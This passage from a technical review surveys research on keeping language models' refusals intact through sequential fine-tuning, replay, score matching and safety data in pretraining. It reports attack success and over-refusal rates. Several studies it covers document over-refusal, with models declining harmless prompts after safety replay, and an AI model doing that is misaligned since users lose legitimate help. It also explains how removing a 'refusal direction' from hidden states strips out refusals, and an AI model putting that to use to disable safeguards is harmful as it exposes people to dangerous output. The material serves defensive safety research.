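Most of the experiments so far fine-tuned a model only once, but a company may train the same model on one task after another, and each round could weaken refusals further. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (October 2026) trained two aligned models on three harmless tasks in a row, with and without replay. Replaying written safe answers nearly eliminated harmful answers but made the models refuse many more harmless requests. Matching the original model's output scores kept each model close to its starting point, which protects users only if the original model was safe.

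### Four versions of the same training

The researchers used aligned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each model learned to complete Python code, summarize German texts and answer science questions, with 5,000 examples per task and three passes through each set. They used LoRA with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, which did more damage than 2 × 10⁻⁵ in the DataRx experiments.

The versions with replay added 500 WildJailbreak examples at each stage: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless look-alikes with helpful answers. Safety examples therefore made up 9.1% of each stage's data, and refusals alone 6.4%. All four versions follow one formula:

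total loss = task loss + β × loss on written answers + α × score-matching penalty

The penalty is the same as in DER. When α and β are both zero, the method is plain fine-tuning. A positive β trains the model to write the answers in the safety examples, and a positive α trains it to match the original scores. The fourth version does both. The scores always come from the model as it was before the first task, so the target stays the same across all three tasks.

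The written-answer and score-matching methods use the same examples equally often, which was probably not true of ordinary mixing and DER in Alssum and colleagues' tests. Replay lengthens training from 936 weight updates per task to 1,032. When the researchers gave plain fine-tuning the longer schedule, its average attack success rate (ASR) changed by at most 3.3 points.

They measured ASR on 240 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests with its own judge model. They measured over-refusal on 500 prompts from the hard part of OR-Bench and on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. Before fine-tuning, Mistral answered 52.1% of the HarmBench requests harmfully and refused 13.0% of the OR-Bench prompts, while Llama answered 5.8% harmfully and refused 72.4%.

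### How the damage builds up

Without replay, both models ended with a higher ASR than they started with in all six task orders. The table averages these orders, so each task comes first, second and third equally often, and the trend isn't due to any one task.

| Model | Original | After one task | After two tasks | After three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 68.7% |
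| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 23.2% | 29.7% | 33.5% |

The first task did the most damage to both models. Llama's ASR kept rising by smaller amounts, and Mistral's leveled off after two tasks.

Final ASR depended heavily on the order of the tasks. It ranged from 57.9% to 76.2% for Mistral and from 19.6% to 52.1% for Llama, and was highest when the science questions came last.

| Position of the science questions | Mistral-7B, final ASR | Llama-3-8B, final ASR |
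|---|---|---|
| First | 60.2% | 23.8% |
| Second | 70.4% | 29.2% |
| Last | 75.4% | 47.7% |

The science questions weren't especially harmful when Llama learned them first, raising its ASR only from 5.8% to 10.4%. When it learned them after the other two tasks, its ASR rose from 30.4% to 43.3% in one order and to 52.1% in the other. A developer who tested the science data only on the original model would have badly underestimated the risk. Later training can reverse some of the damage. In one order with the science questions second, Llama's ASR fell from 38.8% to 24.6% during the last task.

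The researchers ran each order once, except for one with the science questions last, which they repeated with three random seeds. Across those seeds, the final ASR had a standard deviation of 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama, far less than the gaps between the best and worst orders. Smaller gaps deserve more caution, because Fraser and colleagues found that even trivial changes to a fine-tuning setup can shift safety results.

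Safety also eroded when all three stages used the same task. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado split the 5,000 code examples into three parts and trained on them in sequence, which raised ASR by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama. Llama's increase was about the same after a single stage with all 5,000 examples, so splitting the training into stages seems to have added little damage by itself.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, report a steeper and more regular decline. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on medical, legal and coding data, then on finance and science, again with 5,000 examples per task. Their safety score, from 0 to 100, averages the share of harmful requests refused, truthfulness, and freedom from social bias.

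| Training | Original | Medical | Legal | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Mixing slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the model lost more than 40 points over five tasks. SafeAnchor did much better. It keeps updates at right angles to directions in the weights that matter for safety, penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities on safety examples, and replays safety examples only when a test after a task shows that the model has lost too many refusals.

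The order of the first three tasks hardly mattered in this study. Plain LoRA ended between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders. The way safety was scored may explain some of the disagreement with Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. The score is a three-part average, so losing every refusal could lower it by at most 33 points, and the 48-point drop over three tasks must include large losses in truthfulness, fairness or both. Truthfulness and fairness may depend less on task order than refusals do. The mixed-in data came from BeaverTails, whose answers labeled safe are often poor examples of refusal, so the middle row may understate how well mixing can work.

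### Written answers compared with score matching

The next table gives Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results after all three tasks, averaged over three of the six orders.

| Model | Training | ASR | Refused, OR-Bench hard | Refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Written answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 28.0% |
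| Mistral-7B | Score matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Original model | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | No replay | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Written answers | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Score matching | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Both | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

With written answers, Mistral gave harmful answers to only two or three of the 240 requests, compared with 125 before any fine-tuning. Replay here gave Mistral safety training that the original model had lacked, rather than just preserving old behavior. It also made the model refuse two thirds of the hard harmless prompts. The replay data already included harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but it contained more than twice as many refusals.

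Score matching (DER) left Mistral's ASR at 46.7% because it copies a model that already complied with about half of the harmful requests. It prevented damage from the new tasks but didn't correct existing faults. DER did far better in Alssum and colleagues' tests, probably because their model had just been through safety training and its scores favored refusal much more than Mistral's did.

Score matching worked best on Llama, where it kept both the ASR and the XSTest refusal rate within a point of the original model's. Using written answers instead lowered the ASR by a further 3.7 points, but the model then refused a quarter of XSTest's safe prompts.

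Score matching also preserved Llama's overcaution. The original model refused 72.4% of the OR-Bench prompts, and plain fine-tuning cut this to 11.1%. That drop might have been welcome if the model had not also become more willing to answer harmful requests. Fine-tuning evidently made Llama more compliant in general, and score matching reversed both effects.

A smaller check on Gemma-2-9B, using only one task order, showed a similar pattern. The original model had an ASR of 2.1% and refused 79.0% of the OR-Bench prompts. With written answers, the ASR was 1.2% and the refusal rate was 91.6%. With score matching, they were 2.1% and 82.4%.

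### Combining the two and changing the replay examples

Using both kinds of replay kept the attack success rate (ASR) low in every task order. Across all six orders, the ASR averaged 7.4% for Mistral and 1.1% for Llama. For Llama, adding score matching to written answers more than halved refusals on XSTest and left the ASR about the same. The gain was smaller for Mistral, where refusals fell by 6 points on OR-Bench and 11 on XSTest, but the ASR rose by 6 points.

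The effects of written answers and score matching don't add up. On Mistral, written answers lowered the ASR by 68.6 points when added to plain fine-tuning and by 39.6 points when added to score matching. On Llama the reductions were 37.1 and 3.5 points, but we can learn little from this about how the two interact, because score matching had already lowered the ASR to 4.9%, which left little room for a further drop.

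For a model that starts out safe, such as Llama, score matching alone looks like a better choice than written answers alone or the two combined. On a separate set of 320 harmful OR-Bench requests, Llama's ASR was 2.9% with score matching alone and 4.7% with both kinds of replay, compared with 4.1% for the original model. Score matching also caused fewer false refusals on XSTest. Mistral, by contrast, needs a method that corrects its answers to harmful requests.

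Changing the mix of replay examples is another way to reduce over-refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the combined method on Mistral in two task orders, using 250 harmful and 250 harmless examples instead of 350 harmful and 150 harmless.

| Task order | Replay examples | ASR | Refused, OR-Bench hard | Refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions first | 70% harmful | 8.3% | 58.8% | 17.6% |
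| Science questions first | 50% harmful | 13.8% | 48.0% | 16.0% |
| Science questions last | 70% harmful | 6.7% | 64.6% | 17.6% |
| Science questions last | 50% harmful | 7.9% | 50.0% | 16.8% |

The even mix avoided between 54 and 73 false refusals out of 500 and allowed between 3 and 13 more harmful answers out of 240. That may be a good trade for many products, but the model still refused about half of the hard harmless prompts, nearly four times as many as the original model. The test also doesn't show whether the extra look-alikes or having fewer refusal examples caused these changes. Adding 200 look-alikes while keeping all 350 refusal examples would separate the two effects.

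The task scores don't show this over-refusal, because code, German texts and science questions rarely sound dangerous. A model can do well on all three and still refuse to tell a customer how to kill weeds. Mistral's score for code completion, which measures how closely its code matches the correct code, rose from 9.8 to between 53.2 and 54.1 with all four kinds of training. Replay also seemed to help the models retain slightly more of what they had learned from earlier tasks. A developer who checks only task accuracy and ASR would therefore choose written answers and learn about the false refusals from users.

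Correcting the weights after training has a similar drawback. Applying SafeLoRA to the models trained without replay lowered Llama's ASR from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised refusals on the OR-Bench prompts from 11.1% to 43.7%. With the same settings, Mistral's ASR rose slightly, from 69.6% to 72.4%. Correcting every adapted weight matrix lowered Mistral's ASR from 77.5% to 50.4% in the one task order the researchers tried. They didn't measure task performance after these corrections, so some of the safety gain could come from undoing what the models had learned.

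### Copying a safer model

Score matching can also copy a model other than the original. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) create a safer model to copy by adding a "refusal direction" to the original model's hidden states as it runs. The altered model refuses nearly everything, including harmless requests. To keep the trained model from doing the same, they train it only on harmful requests and compare scores for only 50 tokens that the added direction makes much more likely.

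The model being trained writes its own answers to 100 harmful requests. At every position in an answer, the loss is:

loss = sum over the 50 tokens of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the probability the model gives a token, and q is the probability the safer copy gives it. Increasing p lowers the loss whenever p is below about 37% of q. A model about to comply probably gives refusal words a probability far below that threshold, so training makes those words more likely.

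Averaged over seven sets of harmful requests, the ASR fell for all four models, from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B but only from 3.8% to 3.5% for Llama-3-8B. Qwen's answers to ordinary instructions stayed nearly as good: a judge preferred them to an older model's 94% of the time, down from 96%. But ordinary instructions seldom resemble harmful ones, so this is weak evidence about the kind of over-refusal that Mistral developed. Li and colleagues also trained without task data, and none of their four models started out nearly as unsafe as Mistral.

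### What happened to the refusal direction

The refusal direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They averaged a model's hidden states over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction, r. Removing it from a hidden state h gives:

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

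Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. For example, if h is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). After this removal at every layer and token, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to answer them. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado calculated a new direction for each fine-tuned model and compared it with the original model's using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They then removed each model's own direction and counted how many of its refusals on 60 other prompts disappeared.

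| Model | Training | Similarity to original direction | Prompts refused before removal | Refusals eliminated by removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Original model | 1.000 | 72% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | No replay | 0.737 | 15% | −29% |
| Mistral-7B | Written answers | 0.718 | 99% | 19% |
| Mistral-7B | Score matching | 0.976 | 70% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | Both | 0.960 | 94% | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B | Original model | 1.000 | 97% | 69% |
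| Llama-3-8B | No replay | 0.891 | 64% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | Written answers | 0.827 | 100% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Score matching | 0.995 | 98% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | Both | 0.992 | 95% | 54% |

The negative figure means removal slightly increased refusals. Mistral without replay refused only about 9 of the 60 prompts, so a different result on two or three prompts is enough to make the figure negative.

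Similarity to the original direction was a poor predictor of safety. In Mistral, plain fine-tuning and written answers turned the direction by almost the same amount, but the attack success rate was 69.6% with plain fine-tuning and 1.0% with written answers. Score matching barely moved the direction, but the attack success rate was still near 50%.

Asif and Amiri had found a closer link between drift and ASR. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples, the refusal directions drifted steadily as the ASR rose. The two increased together because that training only made the model less safe. Training that makes a model safer can also change the refusal direction, so keeping it fixed, as their RefusalGuard method does, seems useful for preserving a safe model's behavior but not for improving an unsafe one.

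### Why Llama's refusals survived the removal

After training on written answers, Llama refused all 60 prompts, and removing its refusal direction eliminated only 6% of those refusals. The figure was already 3% after the first task. It averaged 6%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, in the task order that the researchers repeated with three seeds. The calculated direction still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the model's refusals no longer depended much on it.

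This doesn't establish that refusal now depends on many directions. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado calculated the direction at only one layer per model, and they point out that a different single direction, or one from another layer, might still control refusal. They also didn't try attacks that adapt to the model, so removing this direction is a narrow test of how robust the refusals are.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing to assist with crime, declining to give professional advice and saying that a question is incomplete. In Gemma-2-9B, the similarity between two of these directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still declined 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond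 their abilities. Removing a direction calculated from all 11 kinds together suppressed refusals much more broadly, including in Llama-3-8B. The same approach might work on the Llama model trained with written answers.

The wording of the replayed refusals could explain why the old direction lost its influence. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that when most refusals in the training data start with the same word, training pushes the hidden states in nearly the same direction each time. To test this, he trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with between 1 and 16 different first words. He compared the versions once each refused about 60% of the time. The more varied the first words, the fewer refusals disappeared when he removed the direction.

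The WildJailbreak refusals that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replayed do vary in this way. Labunets found that their first words were much more diverse than those of OLMo's own refusals to the same requests. Training on them could have given Llama new ways to start a refusal, whereas score matching would have kept its old ones. Longer refusals may have a similar effect. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on refusals that first describe the topic and end with an ethical explanation. After the removal, this model still refused 93% of harmful requests, compared with 21% for the original model.

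The explanation is untested for Llama-3-8B and doesn't account for the difference between models. The same kind of replay data left Mistral more dependent on its direction, with 19% of refusals eliminated, and Gemma was in between at 15%. Repeating the training with replayed refusals rewritten to start with the same words would show how much the openings matter.

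## Safety data before, during or after task training

Developers can add safety examples during pretraining, mix them into the task data, or use them in a short safety stage after the model has learned the task. In experiments that reverse the order of the stages, models usually keep more of their safety training when it comes last. However, a late safety stage can make a model refuse too much, and in reasoning models it can undo much of the earlier training. In the most direct comparison, mixing worked about as well as a later stage and caused slightly fewer false refusals.

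### Safety training first or last

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on two tasks in a row, then repeated the training in the opposite order. Each pair combined a skill task with a safety task. The skill tasks were answering science questions (ARC), five-choice commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA) and yes-or-no commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA 2). The safety tasks were judging whether a statement about a demographic group is toxic (ToxiGenQA), answering questions that invite stereotyped answers (BBQ) and replying graciously to someone who objects to an offensive remark (SaFeRDialogues). Each stage had 100 weight updates.

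They measure forgetting as a loss of accuracy on the first task, A, after training on the second, B:

forgetting of A = accuracy on A after training on A − accuracy on A after training on A and then B

The table gives this loss in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Skill task | Safety task | Skill forgotten when safety came last | Safety forgotten when the skill came last |
|---|---|---|---|
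| ARC | ToxiGenQA | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| ARC | BBQ | 1.0 | 43.5 |
| ARC | SaFeRDialogues | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | ToxiGenQA | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | BBQ | 16.9 | 46.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | SaFeRDialogues | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| CommonsenseQA 2 | ToxiGenQA | 9.3 | 38.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2 | BBQ | 7.4 | 13.5 |
| CommonsenseQA 2 | SaFeRDialogues | −1.0 | 4.4 |

The model lost more points on the safety task than on the skill in all nine pairs, with average losses of 17.9 and 3.8 points. But point losses understate forgetting on tasks the model was never good at. For example, at its best it answered only about 61% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and guessing would give about 50%, so it had only about 11 points to lose. It lost 7.4 of them when it was trained on BBQ, the safety task in that pair. On BBQ, it lost 13.5 of about 65 points, so it forgot a larger share of the skill than of the safety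 task.

To explain the pattern, Ung and colleagues use an approximate upper limit on the damage:

rise in loss on the first task ≤ ½ × sharpness × (distance the weights move)²

Sharpness describes how steeply the first task's loss can rise as the weights move away from where training left them. It was much higher for BBQ and ToxiGenQA than for the skills. It also explained 85% of the variation in average forgetting, though this result is suggestive at best because it comes from only six tasks.

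Higher learning rates in the second stage caused more forgetting, which is consistent with the formula. Higher rates in the first stage reduced later forgetting of BBQ and SaFeRDialogues but increased it for ToxiGenQA, perhaps because the model had learned ToxiGenQA poorly at the lowest rate and so had less to forget.

Accuracy also fell unevenly across groups, which the average does not show. On ToxiGenQA, it fell most for statements about Muslims, whichever skill the model learned second. After training on the yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell 10 points more for this group than on average.

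A third stage, which trained on the safety task again, recovered most of the lost safety accuracy. Training for 100 updates on a random 5% of the original safety data nearly restored the earlier accuracy. For ToxiGenQA and BBQ, that 5% is about 112 examples, each repeated more than 100 times. With all the safety data, most of the gain came in the first five updates. Accuracy on the skill tasks fell slightly, with the largest drops on CommonsenseQA 2.

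These tasks mostly test whether a model picks the right label, so the results may not carry over to refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares the order of teaching a model to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions it can't answer. Teaching the safety refusals first led to substantially worse general ability and factual accuracy, while teaching them last preserved both and still produced the intended refusals. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* found that the order of harmless tasks also matters when a model is trained on three in a row.

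### Mixing compared with a later safety stage

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) compared mixing safety examples into task fine-tuning with adding them in a later stage, using models that read both images and text. Developers build such a model by connecting an image encoder to a language model, often an aligned one, and fine-tuning on questions about images. This fine-tuning makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even those without an image. Harmful material in the training data was part of the cause, but removing the examples that Llama Guard flagged only partly restored safety.

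The researchers created VLGuard, a training set of 2,000 images and about 3,000 requests with answers. Each harmless image comes with one harmless and one harmful request, and each harmful image comes with a single request that the model should decline. To test mixing in safety data during training, they added VLGuard to the full image-training data and retrained the model. To test adding it afterward, they trained the finished model on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary examples from its original training.

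The table gives the share of requests that each model answered. The harmful text requests are from AdvBench, with an added instruction to begin the answer by agreeing. The image requests are harmful questions about harmless images, and the safe prompts are from XSTest.

| Model | Safety data | Harmful text requests | Harmful image requests | Safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | None | 78.3% | 87.5% | 91.2% |
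| LLaVA-7B | Mixed in | 10.6% | 0.9% | 82.4% |
| LLaVA-7B | Later stage | 13.1% | 0.9% | 80.8% |
| LLaVA-13B | None | 74.2% | 80.7% | 85.2% |
| LLaVA-13B | Mixed in | 8.5% | 0.9% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-13B | Later stage | 6.2% | 1.3% | 77.2% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | None | 22.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | Mixed in | 5.1% | 6.3% | 84.0% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | Later stage | 4.8% | 5.2% | 81.2% |

Neither method was consistently safer, but the mixed models had a modest advantage in answering safe prompts. They answered between 1 and 17 more of the 250 prompts in each of the five comparisons, including two that used LoRA for the LLaVA models.

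The two methods also differed in their share of safety data. By Zong and colleagues' count, VLGuard made up only 0.3% of LLaVA's mixed data and 0.1% of MiniGPT-v2's, whereas it supplied more than a third of the examples in the later stage. The small shares seem surprisingly effective, given that a 2% share removed less than half of the damage to GPT-3.5 in Qi and colleagues' experiment. VLGuard contains three times as many examples as that mixture did, so the number of safety examples may matter more than their share when the task data are this large. VLGuard's training and test requests also come from the same process, which makes the results on images look better than they would on unfamiliar requests.

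If a model has already been trained on its task, adding safety data in a later stage takes much less compute than repeating the task training. For LLaVA-7B, the later stage took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs. However, the safety data needs to be mixed with ordinary examples. When Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-7B on the VLGuard safety data alone, it answered only 41.6% of the safe prompts. Adding 5,000 examples from LLaVA's own training raised this to 80.8%, and 5,000 text-only Alpaca examples worked equally well.

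The choice of ordinary examples may matter more for models other than LLaVA. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that a VLGuard stage with LLaVA's examples made InternVL2-8B noticeably less helpful, while LLaVA stayed as helpful as before. The paper attributes LLaVA's result to the examples matching its original training data.

### Alternating blocks of safety and task data

A schedule can also fall between mixing and separate stages. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, alternate between blocks of training on safety examples and blocks on task data, and penalize each block for moving the weights away from where the previous one ended:

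safety block: minimize safety loss + (ρ/2) × ‖w − w_task‖²

task block: minimize task loss + (ρ/2) × ‖w − w_safety‖²

Here w is the current weights, w_task is the weights at the end of the last task block, w_safety is the weights at the end of the last safety block, and ρ is the strength of the penalty. By default, Lisa trains for 100 steps on safety data, then 900 on task data, and repeats. Without the penalty, the long task block can move the weights far from where the short safety block left them. Unlike EWC, Lisa applies the same penalty strength to all weights and updates its reference point after every block.

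Huang and colleagues first aligned Llama-2-7B using BeaverTails answers labeled safe, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 movie-review examples. The harmful rate in the table is the share of answers that a BeaverTails classifier flagged.

| Method | Harmful rate, harmless data | Harmful rate, 10% harmful data | Reviews correct, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.6% | 51.6% | 95.0% |
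| Ordinary mixing | 33.8% | 43.9% | 95.2% |
| Alternating, no penalty | 34.3% | 49.0% | 95.2% |
| Lisa | 34.9% | 40.2% | 94.8% |
| Penalty, no safety data | 31.4% | 32.3% | 87.3% |

With harmless data, Lisa did no better than plain fine-tuning. The starting model was weakly aligned, and even a run with only safety steps still had a harmful rate of 34.0%, so any schedule had little safety to preserve. The weak BeaverTails answers may be the cause.

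When a tenth of the data was harmful, Lisa gave a lower harmful rate than mixing, mostly because of the penalty. Alternating without the penalty did worse than mixing on the reviews and only slightly better on math. Raising the penalty weight ρ from 0 to 10 lowered the harmful rate from 49.0% to 36.3% and reduced accuracy by about one point. The loss in accuracy was larger on math problems, where Lisa's Llama-2 model solved 17.9%, compared with 22.1% after plain fine-tuning.

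*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) reports larger differences for Llama-3.1-8B on news classification, apparently also with a tenth of the data harmful. With 500 safety examples in the mixture, the model had attack success rates of 15.7%, 46.0% and 84.5% on three tests. With Lisa, the rates were 1.0%, 3.5% and 13.5%, but accuracy on the news task was 79.4% instead of 90.8%. The safety examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, so examples with clearer refusals might have narrowed the gap in attack success.

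No published experiment seems to test where in a single fine-tuning run a fixed set of safety examples should go. One could train on the same 250 examples at the start, throughout or at the end of the run, and compare how often the resulting models refuse harmful requests. Results from training on safety data in a separate stage suggest that the end would work best, but they may not transfer to a single run because many training schedules shrink the learning rate toward zero. The last examples in such a run change the weights least, whereas a separate safety stage usually starts with a fresh learning rate.

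### What late safety training costs reasoning models

Developers often add reasoning training to a model that is already aligned. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the effects of safety training done after reasoning training. They trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5-32B, for five passes on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful request with the same brief reasoning and a refusal. SafeChain contains long reasoning written by a model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of math and science questions.

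| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. A plausible cause is that training on 1,000 examples with the same few words of reasoning teaches the model to stop reasoning early, including on math. SafeChain harmed reasoning less but also prevented fewer harmful answers. On a second model, LIMO-32B, it lowered accuracy on science questions by 8 points without reducing harmful answers.

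A month later, *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reported almost no loss with the same number of examples. The researchers collected about 41,000 harmful requests and had DeepSeek-R1 reason about each one using a written safety policy. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the relevant rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and the researchers chose 1,000 of these to cover different kinds of harm and different sources.

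The five models trained in the experiments had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. The safety figure is the share of safe answers on four tests, and the reasoning figure is average accuracy on five tests of math, code and knowledge.

| Model | Safe answers before | After | Reasoning before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
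| Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. The 7B model gave 70.6% safe answers after training on all 40,000 SafeChain examples, compared with 93.3% after training on STAR-1's 1,000. The written reasoning in the examples also mattered, especially for small models. Without it, the 1.5B model gave 54.1% safe answers instead of 90.3%.

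At least two differences between the studies could explain their disagreement about reasoning. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high as Wang and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues also had a closer match between data and model, since DeepSeek-R1 had written both the safety examples and the answers from which their models learned to reason. A result in *Safety Tax* suggests that the match may matter. Training on SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek-trained model's score on science questions by only 1 point, compared with 7 for s1.1-32B.

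*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* tests the second explanation by having the model reword the safety data before training on it. The experiment used a smaller model, s1.1-7B, and the higher learning rate. Average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5% with DirectRefusal, 21.1% with the R1-ACT dataset and 40.7% with STAR-1. With the reworded versions, it was 48.7%, 42.3% and 44.1%, respectively, while the share of safe answers dropped by at most about 3 points.

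Rewording recovered most of the loss from DirectRefusal but little of the loss from STAR-1. This model also lost 17 points with STAR-1, while most of Wang and colleagues' models lost 1 to 3. The learning rate may explain the rest, though neither group tested different learning rates on the same model. Accuracy also fell further as the researchers added more of the original safety data, and they report that 10 examples were enough to bring out refusals.

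None of these safety stages included ordinary reasoning problems, so they resemble Zong and colleagues' stage with safety data alone, which made LLaVA refuse most harmless prompts. STAR-1 also caused over-refusal. When Wang and colleagues added 915 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, two of the models answered 78.1% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 68.9%. Average reasoning accuracy rose from 56.3% to 57.2%, while the share of safe answers fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. Mixing reasoning problems into the safety stage might protect reasoning better still. *SAVeR²* (2026) instead uses a short supervised warm-up followed by reinforcement learning on safety examples of moderate difficulty.

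### Safety data in pretraining

The opposite strategy is to teach safety so early that later training is less likely to remove it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that attacks on models still have a low success rate after fine-tuning on GSM8K if the models' pretraining data include rewritten versions of harmful text, refusals and moral education. Removing harmful text alone worked less well.

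Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced this kind of safety data at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. The models that never received it saw only text rated safe. All the models had the same instruction and safety training, then trained for one pass through GSM8K.

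With ordinary text generation, the models that started getting safety data 20% of the way through pretraining were the safest after the math training. Starting at the beginning worked better when text was generated with a search method that discards continuations the model associates with harmful content. The researchers suggest that a model may learn safety more robustly once it has a basic grasp of language. But an earlier start also meant more safety data in total, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of data, which suggests that timing had some effect of its own.

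*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) varied when a model was trained on safety data while keeping the amount fixed. Two versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, already pretrained on 49 billion tokens, were trained on 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million of filtered web text, in opposite orders. The safety text described harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. Both versions then had the same instruction training, which included refusals, and the same preference tuning for helpfulness. The table shows how many percentage points each version's refusal rate fell during the preference tuning, averaged over three runs.

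| Order in late pretraining | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety text, then web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |
| Web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |

Safety text protected refusals much better when it came last. This doesn't contradict Sam and colleagues, because this experiment varied when the safety data ended. They varied when it started, and all their models with safety data continued to receive it until pretraining ended.

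In the main experiment, with a single 500-million-token block, the model given safety text did not refuse more often after instruction training than the one given web text. Tests at that point would have missed the difference in how well the refusals lasted. The difference also appeared when reinforcement learning on simple arithmetic replaced the preference tuning. Both models learned the arithmetic equally well, but refusals fell by 6.1 points in the model given safety text and by 16.9 points in the model given web text.

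The two models barely differed when measured by a harm classifier instead of refusal phrases, and the one that had looked safer also refused more harmless prompts. The benefit shrank when the same 500 million tokens of safety text came later in a longer pretraining run. It was 9.1 points when the safety text equaled 1% of the earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1%, and about 0.5 points at 0.0125%, which was the share after 4 trillion tokens. Keeping the share at 1% after 4 trillion tokens would take 40 billion tokens of safety text.

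Other work on pretraining also finds lasting effects and some overcaution. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models pretrained on positive text about AI remained better aligned after identical post-training, but this tests the developer's own later training stages, not a user's fine-tuning. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that inserting reflections on safety into pretraining lowered a base model's attack success rate from 9.9% to between 1.0% and 2.9%. It also describes SafeLM, a safety-pretrained model, refusing to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style.

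Few organizations can afford to repeat pretraining. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) examines whether distillation can pass the benefits of safety pretraining to other models, and tests those models after fine-tuning on GSM8K. If this transfer works, developers could add this kind of protection to an existing model before users fine-tune it.

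## Ordinary chat data mixed into training that causes broad misalignment

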